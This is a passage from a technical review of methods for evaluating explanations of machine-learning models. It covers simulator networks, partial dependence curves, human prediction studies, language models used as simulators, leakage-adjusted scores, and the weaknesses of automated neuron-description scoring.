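The LSTM results are less reassuring because random marks raised accuracy by 4.7 points and label marks by 6.3, close to the 7.0 points from the teacher's attention. Neither control result was statistically significant, but they suggest that much of this student's improvement may have come simply from having a second task. The ranking of methods also varied with the student. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, ranked near the bottom for the smaller BERT student with the second task and near the top for a larger one. Across all combinations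 of student and training method, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

Explanations that help a student network predict the teacher's output may not help people do so. Pruthi and colleagues had 30 crowd workers study 40 reviews with explanations and then predict the teacher's output on 20 reviews without them. Workers who saw attention-based marks were right 69% of the time, and those who saw random marks were right 75% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the student test is not designed to reproduce the conditions of a human study.

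Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to translation in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. Their student also receives the attributions during the test, and these depend on the finished translation, so they use the scores only to compare methods. Attention again did well. They also trained another network to reproduce each method's attributions, and the ones it could reproduce most accurately were the most useful to the student. An explanation may therefore score well on the student test partly because its form is easy for a network to learn.

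### Adding up the curves

Some explanations can be turned into predictions without a reader. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) use a fixed rule to turn an explanation into a predictor, then measure how well that predictor reproduces the model's outputs on held-out data.

The simplest case is a *partial dependence plot* (PDP), which shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To draw the curve for income, a researcher sets every applicant's income to 10,000, leaves the other facts alone and averages the model's outputs. The researcher then repeats this at 20,000, 30,000 and so on. Selbæk and Hammer shift each curve so that its average is zero, and add up the readings:

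g(x) = average output + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Here cⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the curve for feature j at the value xⱼ. The score is R² = 1 − (mean squared error of g) / (variance of the model's outputs). It is 1 if g matches the model exactly, 0 if g does only as well as always predicting the average output, and negative if g does worse.

Two models each take two features, x₁ and x₂. One returns x₁ + x₂ and the other returns x₁ × x₂. The features are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average zero.

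| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Rebuilt from its curves | x₁ × x₂ | Rebuilt from its curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

For the sum, the outputs at x₁ = 1 are 2 and 0, which average 1, so the curve for x₁ has height 1 there. At x₁ = −1 its height is −1. The curve for x₂ is the same, and adding the two curves recovers every output, so R² is 1. For the product, the outputs at x₁ = 1 are 1 and −1, which average zero, as do the outputs at x₁ = −1. The curve for x₂ is the same, so both curves are flat and R² is 0, even though the model depends entirely on the two features.

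Both conditions matter. If x₂ averaged 3 instead of 0, the product's curve for x₁ would be 3x₁. If both features had a variance of 1, this curve would recover 90% of the variance in the outputs. If x₂ always equalled x₁, every output on real data would be x₁², which a single curve for x₁ could describe perfectly. The partial dependence curves would still be flat, because they average over combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur.

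Selbæk and Hammer prove in general that, when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves approximates the model with the smallest squared error of any sum of one-feature curves. The remaining error comes from interactions between features, so a low score means that the model is not additive. The curves are not guaranteed to be the best approximation when features are correlated.

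Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods on 13 real datasets with four types of model. Shapley values (in the SHAP form) and LIME give a number per feature for each input, so they averaged these numbers within bins to get curves. The mean R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects (a variant of PDP designed for correlated features), 0.70 for PDP and 0.54 for LIME. When they shuffled the heights along each curve, all four scores became negative, so the scores depend on the content of the explanations. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP scored slightly lower than PDP, as the theorem predicts.

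They also ran a control with no explanation, applying the same binning to the model's raw outputs. For this comparison, they let a regression choose the weight of each curve. The control reached an average R² of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for PDP and 0.82 for SHAP. If we apply the NSG calculation to these scores, SHAP removed only about a fifth of the control's error.

They used the same shuffling and added noise to test other metrics, since a good metric should rank an intact explanation above a damaged one. Their own metric did so 97% of the time, and an established one called faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time. Two metrics that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on few features ranked the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. Infidelity, which checks an explanation against the effects of small changes to the input, usually ranked the shuffled curves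 above the originals.

Selbæk and Hammer object that the student method confuses the quality of an explanation with the student's ability. A stronger student can learn more from the same explanation, and the ranking of two explanations can reverse when the student changes. DeepLIFT's shifting rank supports this. Comparison with a student trained without explanations controls for what the data alone can teach, but not for how well a given student uses the marks.

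A fixed rule avoids that problem, but it can't adjust for consistent errors in an explanation. LIME systematically understates the size of effects, and its R² rose from 0.54 to 0.76 once a regression could rescale its curves, so much of its low score came from an error that a reader could learn to correct. The rule also gives no credit for describing an interaction, such as "approve if debts are below a third of income", and it doesn't work on self-explanations written in ordinary prose.

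## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

People have their own opinions about the right answer, forget what they have read and get tired, so researchers have had to design experiments that account for this. Five studies published between 2018 and 2021 set many of the precedents for these designs, using models that are small by today's standards.

### Learning from examples alone

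In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 crowd workers saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others tried to pick its exact answer from a list. They practised on 50 images and took the test on the other 50.

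After each practice prediction, some workers saw what the model had done. This feedback raised test accuracy from 63% to 76% for predicting whether the model would succeed, and from 21% to 51% for predicting its exact answer. Workers picked up on the model's habits, such as often answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image shows.

Other workers received feedback and one of three kinds of explanation: a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the image regions and question words that the model weighted most, or a heat map from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions behind a particular answer. During both practice and the test, they saw the explanation for the same image whose answer they had to predict. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of workers who had only feedback. Showing explanations only during practice,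 or only during the test to workers without feedback, made no significant difference either.

Some of these explanations may have contained little information that could help people predict the model's failures. When the researchers trained a small network to predict those failures from the model's five highest confidence values, it was right 61% of the time, while always guessing that the model was correct would have scored 58%. A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM heat map reached 73%, compared with 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. The heat maps therefore contained information that the workers didn't manage to use, although the network had far more examples to learn from.

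### Results that vary with the method and the data

Hase and Bansal measured how much explanations help people predict a model's outputs, beyond what they can learn from examples alone. They ran 39 tests with 32 students, using two models. One classified film-review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again, without seeing any explanations while they did so. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, its true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output on an altered version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

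Besides LIME, they tested three methods and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a condition, such as the input containing a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method uses a model that classifies each input by its most similar known example, and shows that example. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the students' average rating of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7.

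| Method | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating | Records: change | Records: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Students started at 63% on the reviews and 71% on the records, and only LIME's gain on the records was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the only significant gain was 9.5 points from prototypes in counterfactual simulation. They made 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance alone. But most of the margins of error were 9 points or more, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

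Individual items suggest why explanations help in some cases. One review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" large positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one, so a reader could infer that the output would still be positive. Five of six students with LIME or prototype explanations predicted this, up from three of six. For another review, Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, but the altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied.

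Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment for *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 crowd workers and six attribution methods for images. In each of three rounds, workers studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without explanations. One group never saw explanations. Another saw maps of each image's eye-catching regions, made without reference to the model, to control for the possibility that any map would make people pay more attention.

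In one of the three tasks, the model classified huskies and wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used images of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. Each group's score is its accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, averaged over the three rounds, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

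| Type of map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people's accuracy on huskies and wolves reached 84% in the last round, compared with 63% without explanations. But Grad-CAM had no significant effect on the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Scores on a common faithfulness metric, which deletes pixels much as comprehensiveness deletes words, did not predict which maps would help, and some of the least useful maps scored among the best.

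Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the important part of an image is but not what matters about it. Snow is obvious once a map highlights it, but highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the model responds to its shape or its size. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This correlation comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

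Concept explanations could supply the missing information. One such method, *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), links a model's internal features to parts of an image by blurring a region and checking whether the feature switches off. Geng, Jiang and colleagues tested it on 465 people in an experiment like that of Colin and colleagues. Participants predicted the model's behaviour significantly better with VisionLogic than with two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers. Beating ACE shows little, however, because it scored 1.01 and 0.96 on those tasks, about the same as no explanation. On the foxes, participants did no better with VisionLogic than with no explanation, even though the blurring test had confirmed each highlighted region.

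### Changing an output without being able to predict it

For text, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people much more contact with the model. The study used 173 crowd workers and models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so the workers had few firm opinions of their own. They first guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident without changing the experience it described. During training, they saw the important words highlighted and could watch the model's output and the highlights change as they typed. They saw no highlights in the test, and a control group never saw any.

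None of the explanations significantly improved the workers' predictions. For a BERT model, the control group was right 57% of the time, and the groups with explanations scored between 56% and 61%. Even for a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, accuracy rose only from 53% to 55% when workers saw the weights.

One kind of explanation helped workers edit reviews to reverse BERT's output, though it did not help them predict that output. These workers saw highlights from a simple word-weight model trained to imitate BERT, along with that model's 20 strongest words for each class. In the test, their edits reversed BERT's output on 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for the control group. LIME and integrated gradients did not help workers with the test edits.

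The model trained to imitate BERT agreed with it on 88% of a separate set of reviews, so a reader who could apply all of the imitation's weights would have predicted BERT well. But prediction requires weighing all the words in a review against one another, while a worker can reverse an output using only a few words that push it the right way. Arora and colleagues likewise suggest that people can learn individual associations without understanding how they combine.

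### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a model simple enough to display in full. It estimates the price of a New York apartment as a weighted sum, adding, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, participants were given a version with either two or eight features, and only some in each group could see the weights. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions on almost all the apartments.

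Participants saw ten apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices, then estimated what the model would predict for twelve new ones. Those who had been shown the model's weights could still see them during this test. Participants who saw two weights estimated the model's predictions most accurately, while those who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. The eight weights were a complete and accurate explanation, but using them meant multiplying each weight by a feature of the apartment and adding up the results, for every apartment.

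Being able to predict the two-feature model did not help people use it. After each guess, participants saw the model's actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Both groups would have done better to follow the model on ordinary apartments. The last apartment had three bathrooms but one bedroom, and the model valued it far too highly. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

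Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Transparency therefore doesn't always make people worse at catching errors, but it didn't help them catch more in any of the four experiments.

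Letting people act on an explanation may work better. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a model that detects concepts, such as a bird's breast colour, then uses them to choose between two species of sparrow. Participants who could correct the concepts were better at resisting the model's errors, and correctly classified 65% of the birds it had misclassified. They changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. However, 30 of the 86 people with this option never used it. The study measured how well people classified birds, not how well they predicted the model.

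### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

Explanation methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as accuracy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only accuracy in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They generated jagged curves, adding a peak to those in class A and a valley to those in class B. A fictitious AI classified each curve by its added peak or valley, which covered 15% of the curve's length and was hard to distinguish from the other bumps. A heat map highlighted a stretch of the curve, and the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it overlapped with the added peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

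Each of 200 participants saw maps of a single quality level. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's output on 20 more without feedback. The map stayed visible during the test, but it showed only where to look, so it could not give away the answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | Participants who described the pattern correctly |
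|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the 100% and 85% maps was inconclusive, but participants were significantly less accurate with the 70% and 55% maps. So the accuracy of an explanation does matter when nothing else changes. Earlier studies may have missed this because the methods they compared had similar faithfulness scores, or because those scores measure accuracy poorly. The experiment had no group without a map, so it cannot show whether the worst maps were just useless or drew attention away from the right place.

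Only 23 of the 51 participants who had a perfect map predicted at least 80% of the outputs, and many others did little better than guessing. Twelve of those 23 described the pattern correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none. The other 11 may have learned to use the map without understanding the rule, or struggled to put an abstract shape into words.

### Do people know when an explanation has helped?

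An easier way to evaluate explanations is to ask readers to rate them. Hase and Bansal found that students gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, but these explanations did not significantly improve their predictions. They also checked whether students predicted better on the items whose explanations they rated more highly. For film reviews, they estimated that moving from a rating of 4 to 5 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be no relationship or one large enough to be useful.

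Baer and colleagues found a clearer gap between participants' sense of understanding and their accuracy. With perfect maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although the average participant at both levels was barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero for the imperfect maps, which most needed checking.

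People may be better at judging their own answers. In a bird-identification study in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants rated their confidence at 2.95 out of 4 on average when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong.

### Problems of design and their remedies

If a model is usually right, a participant can predict it well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that always giving the true label would score 50%. Colin and colleagues did the same for the dogs and foxes and also withheld the true labels during training. But a good model makes far fewer mistakes in ordinary use, so accuracy on a balanced set does not show how well users would predict it in practice. Unfamiliar tasks, such as the fake reviews and the artificial curves, can also limit the influence of people's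 own answers. In their study of language models' self-explanations, Hong and Roth told participants to predict what a "robot" would answer rather than give their own answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* instead uses separate scores for choosing the model's answer and choosing the true one, which can reveal confusion between the two but not prevent it.

Separating the effect of explanations from the effects of examples and practice is also hard. Hase and Bansal's students always did the round without explanations first, and Colin and colleagues object that people may improve through practice alone. Colin and colleagues used a different group for each condition, which avoids this problem but requires more participants, because some groups may happen to contain better guessers.

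Forgetting and fatigue can hide a real benefit from explanations. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the examples during the test, and some students reported trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let participants consult earlier examples and limited sessions to five to eight minutes. Arora and colleagues put a test review after every two training reviews, but their sessions lasted 90 minutes. They still found no gain in prediction, so forgetting is unlikely to fully explain the earlier failures.

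Studies with human readers are also expensive. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task, and Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 in total. Many researchers now use language models as readers instead, but Poché and colleagues found signs that language models, too, often answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer.

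## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

A language model can read explanations and predict outputs for far less than human participants cost. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi et al., 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator for about $7. Some projects also produce far more explanations than people could check. OpenAI, for example, generated descriptions of 307,200 neurons. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023) adds that developers cannot tune a method automatically if every adjustment requires a new human study.

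A cheap simulator is useful only if its accuracy rises because the explanation describes the target model. Researchers have found that accuracy can also rise for other reasons, and that an explanation may barely change a simulator's predictions.

### Explanations that give away the answer

*Label leakage* occurs when an explanation helps a simulator by giving away the answer rather than describing how the model decides. One multiple-choice question is about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. If the explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, a simulator can pick "exhaustion" without reading the question.

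Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed a score that limits the effect of leakage. Their simulator was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained to predict the target model's outputs. During training they sometimes hid the input and sometimes the explanation, so they could later test the same simulator with both, with the input alone, or with the explanation alone. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

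LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

LASₖ = (1/nₖ) × Σ (1[y | x, e] − 1[y | x])

LAS₀ is the gain among the n₀ examples whose explanations do not leak, and LAS₁ is the gain among the n₁ examples whose explanations do. The term 1[y | x, e] is 1 if the simulator predicts the target model's output y from the input x and the explanation e, and 0 otherwise. The term 1[y | x] is defined the same way, except that the simulator is given only x.

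Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Right without them | Right with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | +18 points |

The ordinary gain is 18 points, but LAS is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points. The 20 explanations that didn't give away the answer made the simulator slightly worse, and LAS gives them as much weight as the other 80.

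This reduces the credit for leakage without removing it. A model could state its answer in half of its explanations and write nonsense in the other half. If the simulator is right 75% of the time unaided and the nonsense has no effect, LAS is (0 + 25) / 2 = 12.5 points, although no explanation described how the model decides.

The adjustment still changed the results considerably. On a set of commonsense questions, one model chose answers and then justified them. Given these justifications, the simulator predicted 92.3% of the model's answers, compared with 90.1% for answers and explanations written by people. But the model's LAS was −1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since about 85% of the human explanations leaked too. They also asked crowd workers to rate explanations and found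 that the ratings rose with leakage but were unrelated to LAS. Readers may therefore be rewarding explanations for pointing clearly to an answer, which would help explain why ratings were only weakly linked to predictive value in the human studies.

### A benchmark of safety-related questions

ALMANACS prevents this kind of leakage by never showing the simulator an explanation of the test input. The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, including harmful requests, hiring decisions, power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each topic has 15 templates. One template describes a doctor at a small hospital that has received several badly injured patients. Each template has five details that can vary, and each detail has 15 possible values.

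Mills and colleagues chose questions without an objectively correct answer, so that a simulator could not succeed just by knowing the subject. The training questions use only some of the possible values for each detail in a template, while the test questions combine those values in new ways and add values not seen in training. From several hundred templates per topic, they kept the ones on which a simple statistical model generalised worst.

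The target models were Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions with the target model's probability of answering "yes", then estimated that probability for the test question. In the control condition it saw only these examples. In the other conditions, each example came with an explanation. Mills and colleagues measured the error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

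KL = y × ln(y / p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y) / (1 − p))

Here y is the target model's probability of "yes" and p is the simulator's estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. If the true probability is 80% and the simulator estimates 60%, the divergence is 0.09, which is close to the averages in the table.

| Information used for the prediction | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average training answer, without GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
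| Logistic regression, without GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Ten examples, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Examples and counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Examples and the model's own reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Examples and attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Examples and integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A counterfactual here is a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different answer. The attention and integrated gradients explanations list the 25 words with the highest scores. None of the four methods reliably improved on the control. Counterfactuals reduced the error for Flan-Alpaca's answers on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15, but Vicuna's own reasons increased the error on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27. With four methods, two models and 12 topics, some such differences will occur by chance.

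These results could mean either that the explanations were uninformative or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. To find out which, Mills and colleagues replaced the target model with an artificial one that calculates a weighted sum of the five details, and wrote explanations they knew to be true. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which details mattered most and in which direction, and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore apply a good explanation to new cases, at least when the model followed a simple rule that GPT-4 couldn't otherwise guess. A real language model's answers are easier to guess, because GPT-4 can draw on its own predictions of what such a model would say about a moral dilemma.

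### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator's prior knowledge is a bigger problem when the target model's task has right answers. *ConSim* tests concept explanations of models that sort texts into classes, such as occupations or emotions. The simulator first reads a task description, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then usually sees example texts with the target model's outputs, and finally predicts the outputs for new texts that come without explanations.

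The researchers wanted to rank methods for splitting a model's internal activations into concepts. Scores from different datasets and models aren't comparable, so they counted how often each method beat each of the others under identical conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, shared second place. Two older methods, PCA and SVD, ranked below giving no explanation. On a smaller set of experiments, two Gemini models produced rankings similar to GPT-4o-mini's.

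But explanations did not detectably improve GPT-4o-mini's predictions when it could see the real class names. The clear gains appeared only when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

In 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiments with new target models, more datasets and four open simulators. They also added feature attributions and written reasons to the concept explanations. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. With real class names, three of the four simulators again gained only a little from explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern.

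The researchers then removed almost everything from the prompt. The simulator received the task description and the class names, but no explanations and no examples of the target model's behaviour. Its accuracy was still above 0.7 on several datasets. The target model had misclassified half of the texts in these tests, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would have scored 0.5. A score of 0.7 means that it also reproduced at least 40% of the target model's errors:

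0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The simulator had no information about those errors. It may have made the same ones because the texts were ambiguous to both models, or because some of the "correct" labels were wrong. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs, as Hase and Bansal did with people, did not stop these simulators from scoring well without explanations.

Several other results suggest that the simulators were mostly classifying the texts on their own. Three simulators agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions. On film reviews from IMDB, predictions almost always matched the true label, whatever the prompt contained. The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, the explanation from a sparse autoencoder described "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while the one from SVD listed "Scholarship, Ph.D.,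 Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counts against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

Explanations helped most on the hardest task, distinguishing closely related emotions such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators rely on their own knowledge when they can. Explicitly telling them to reproduce another classifier's output, even where their own answer would differ, generally lowered their scores.

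Poché and colleagues call this the *shortcut hypothesis* and say they haven't proved it. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators lacked, in which case small gains would be the right result. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would probably also be better at the task, so its baseline could be higher.

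### Hidden class names

Replacing class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevents a simulator from simply classifying the text. With no examples or explanations, it should do no better than chance. To succeed, it needs to know what the labels mean, which an explanation can provide.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each class has one concept, its own name. With real class names, the explanation amounts to "the model answers 'surgeon' because of the concept 'surgeon'". With hidden names, it links "Class_0" to "surgeon", so the simulator can go back to classifying texts as usual. This baseline scored higher than every real concept method in all the tests with hidden names, even though it contains nothing about how the target model decides and would be the same for any other model that sorts texts into those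 classes.

Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because "teeth" and "Dentistry" identify a dentist just as well. This overlap between concepts and class names also makes the original ranking hard to interpret. A method may have done well because it found the concepts the target model uses, or because its concepts were easy to recognise as names for the classes. Both are often true, since a model that recognises dentists probably responds to words about teeth.

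### Predicting activations from a description

A simulator can also predict what happens inside a model. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote OpenAI's neuron descriptions from passages of text that showed the neuron's activation on each token. A simulator, also GPT-4, then read only the description and some text, and predicted the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations:

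r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)²)

Here a is the actual activation on a token, p is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose a neuron responds to full stops, and its activations on the four tokens of "It was late." are 0, 0, 0 and 8. A simulator given the explanation "activates at the ends of sentences" might predict 0, 0, 5 and 5. The correlation is 20 / √(48 × 25), or 0.58. Predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would score a perfect 1, because correlation does not depend on scale.

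OpenAI found that scores rose when the explainer was a more capable model, and when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its descriptions and revised them. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons and treated each description as a claim about when the neuron is active. Neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would be, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. The same study found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions suggested.

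Researchers have since applied the method to features from sparse autoencoders, and often use a simpler test called *fuzzing*. A language model reads the description of a feature and a short snippet of text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In positive examples, the marked tokens are those where the feature was active. In negative examples, the feature was inactive, and the software selects which tokens to mark.

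### Scoring well without reading the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests if it ignored both the description and the text. Neuronpedia, a website that stores feature descriptions and their scores, has fuzzing results for many GPT-2 features. It does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.

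The software marks the two kinds of example differently. In a positive example, it marks the tokens on which the activation is at least 30% of that snippet's peak, which comes to 1.9 tokens on average. In a negative example, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in the average positive example, which gives 3.6. The number of marks therefore reveals the answer in most cases. A rule that is given the number of marks in the negative examples, and answers "yes" to any snippet with a different number, had a balanced accuracy of 97%. (*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples, so guessing scores 50%.) The language models that had read the descriptions scored 84%.

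This rule has an unfair advantage because it has to be given the number of marks on the negative examples. A second rule needs only the marks themselves, and answers "yes" whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the most-marked snippet in its set. It scored 90% on 500 new features, compared with 84% for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a much smaller set of results for another model, Gemma.

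Tests based on predicting activations contain similar cues. Most of Neuronpedia's stored snippets are 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives a high correlation. In OpenAI's test sets, the five passages with the strongest activations come first in the file, followed by random ones. The table compares simple rules with language models that read the descriptions. Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

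| Test | Simple rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing on GPT-2 features (balanced accuracy) | Count the marks: 0.97 | Stored scorers: 0.84 |
| Activations in stored snippets (correlation) | Choose the middle token: 0.72 | Jev: 0.48 |
| Activations in OpenAI's test sets (correlation) | Choose the first five passages: 0.23 | GPT-4: 0.16 |
| Activations in newly cut snippets (correlation) | Choose the middle token: 0.00 | Jev: 0.33 |

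The existence of a cue doesn't prove that language models use it. The order of OpenAI's files, for example, was never part of GPT-4's input. When Chen gave positive and negative examples the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two models that produced the stored scores, hardly changed. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, seems more likely to have used the marks. It accepted positive examples 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, compared with 4 points for Llama. If those examples were simply harder to judge, Llama's acceptance rate should have fallen sharply too.

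The newly cut snippets provide better evidence that a model can use a description. Chen cut 64-token passages so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them, then compared the real descriptions with shuffled ones from other features. Jev's correlation was 0.33 when it used the real descriptions and 0.01 when it used the shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.02.

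A stored score of 0.84 is therefore little evidence of how good a description is. Stored scores may still be useful for comparing features, since features that scored well on the stored snippets mostly scored well on the new ones too (rank correlation 0.73). Chen's test found no sign that the cues had distorted the ranking, but the test was weak. When Chen planted a cue for half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

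### How closely do models and people agree?

Hase and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between human simulators and a model, T5, on individual items. Three of them acted as the simulator for 600 examples, giving 1,800 responses in total. The human and T5 results agreed on whether an explanation leaked in 78% of cases, but agreed much less on whether it helped, with a rank correlation of 0.29. T5's prediction changed from wrong to right with 159 of the explanations, but only 50 of these did the same for the human reader. Another 104 made no difference to the person, often because the person could already predict the output from the input. T5 was small even by the standards of 2020, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would match people.

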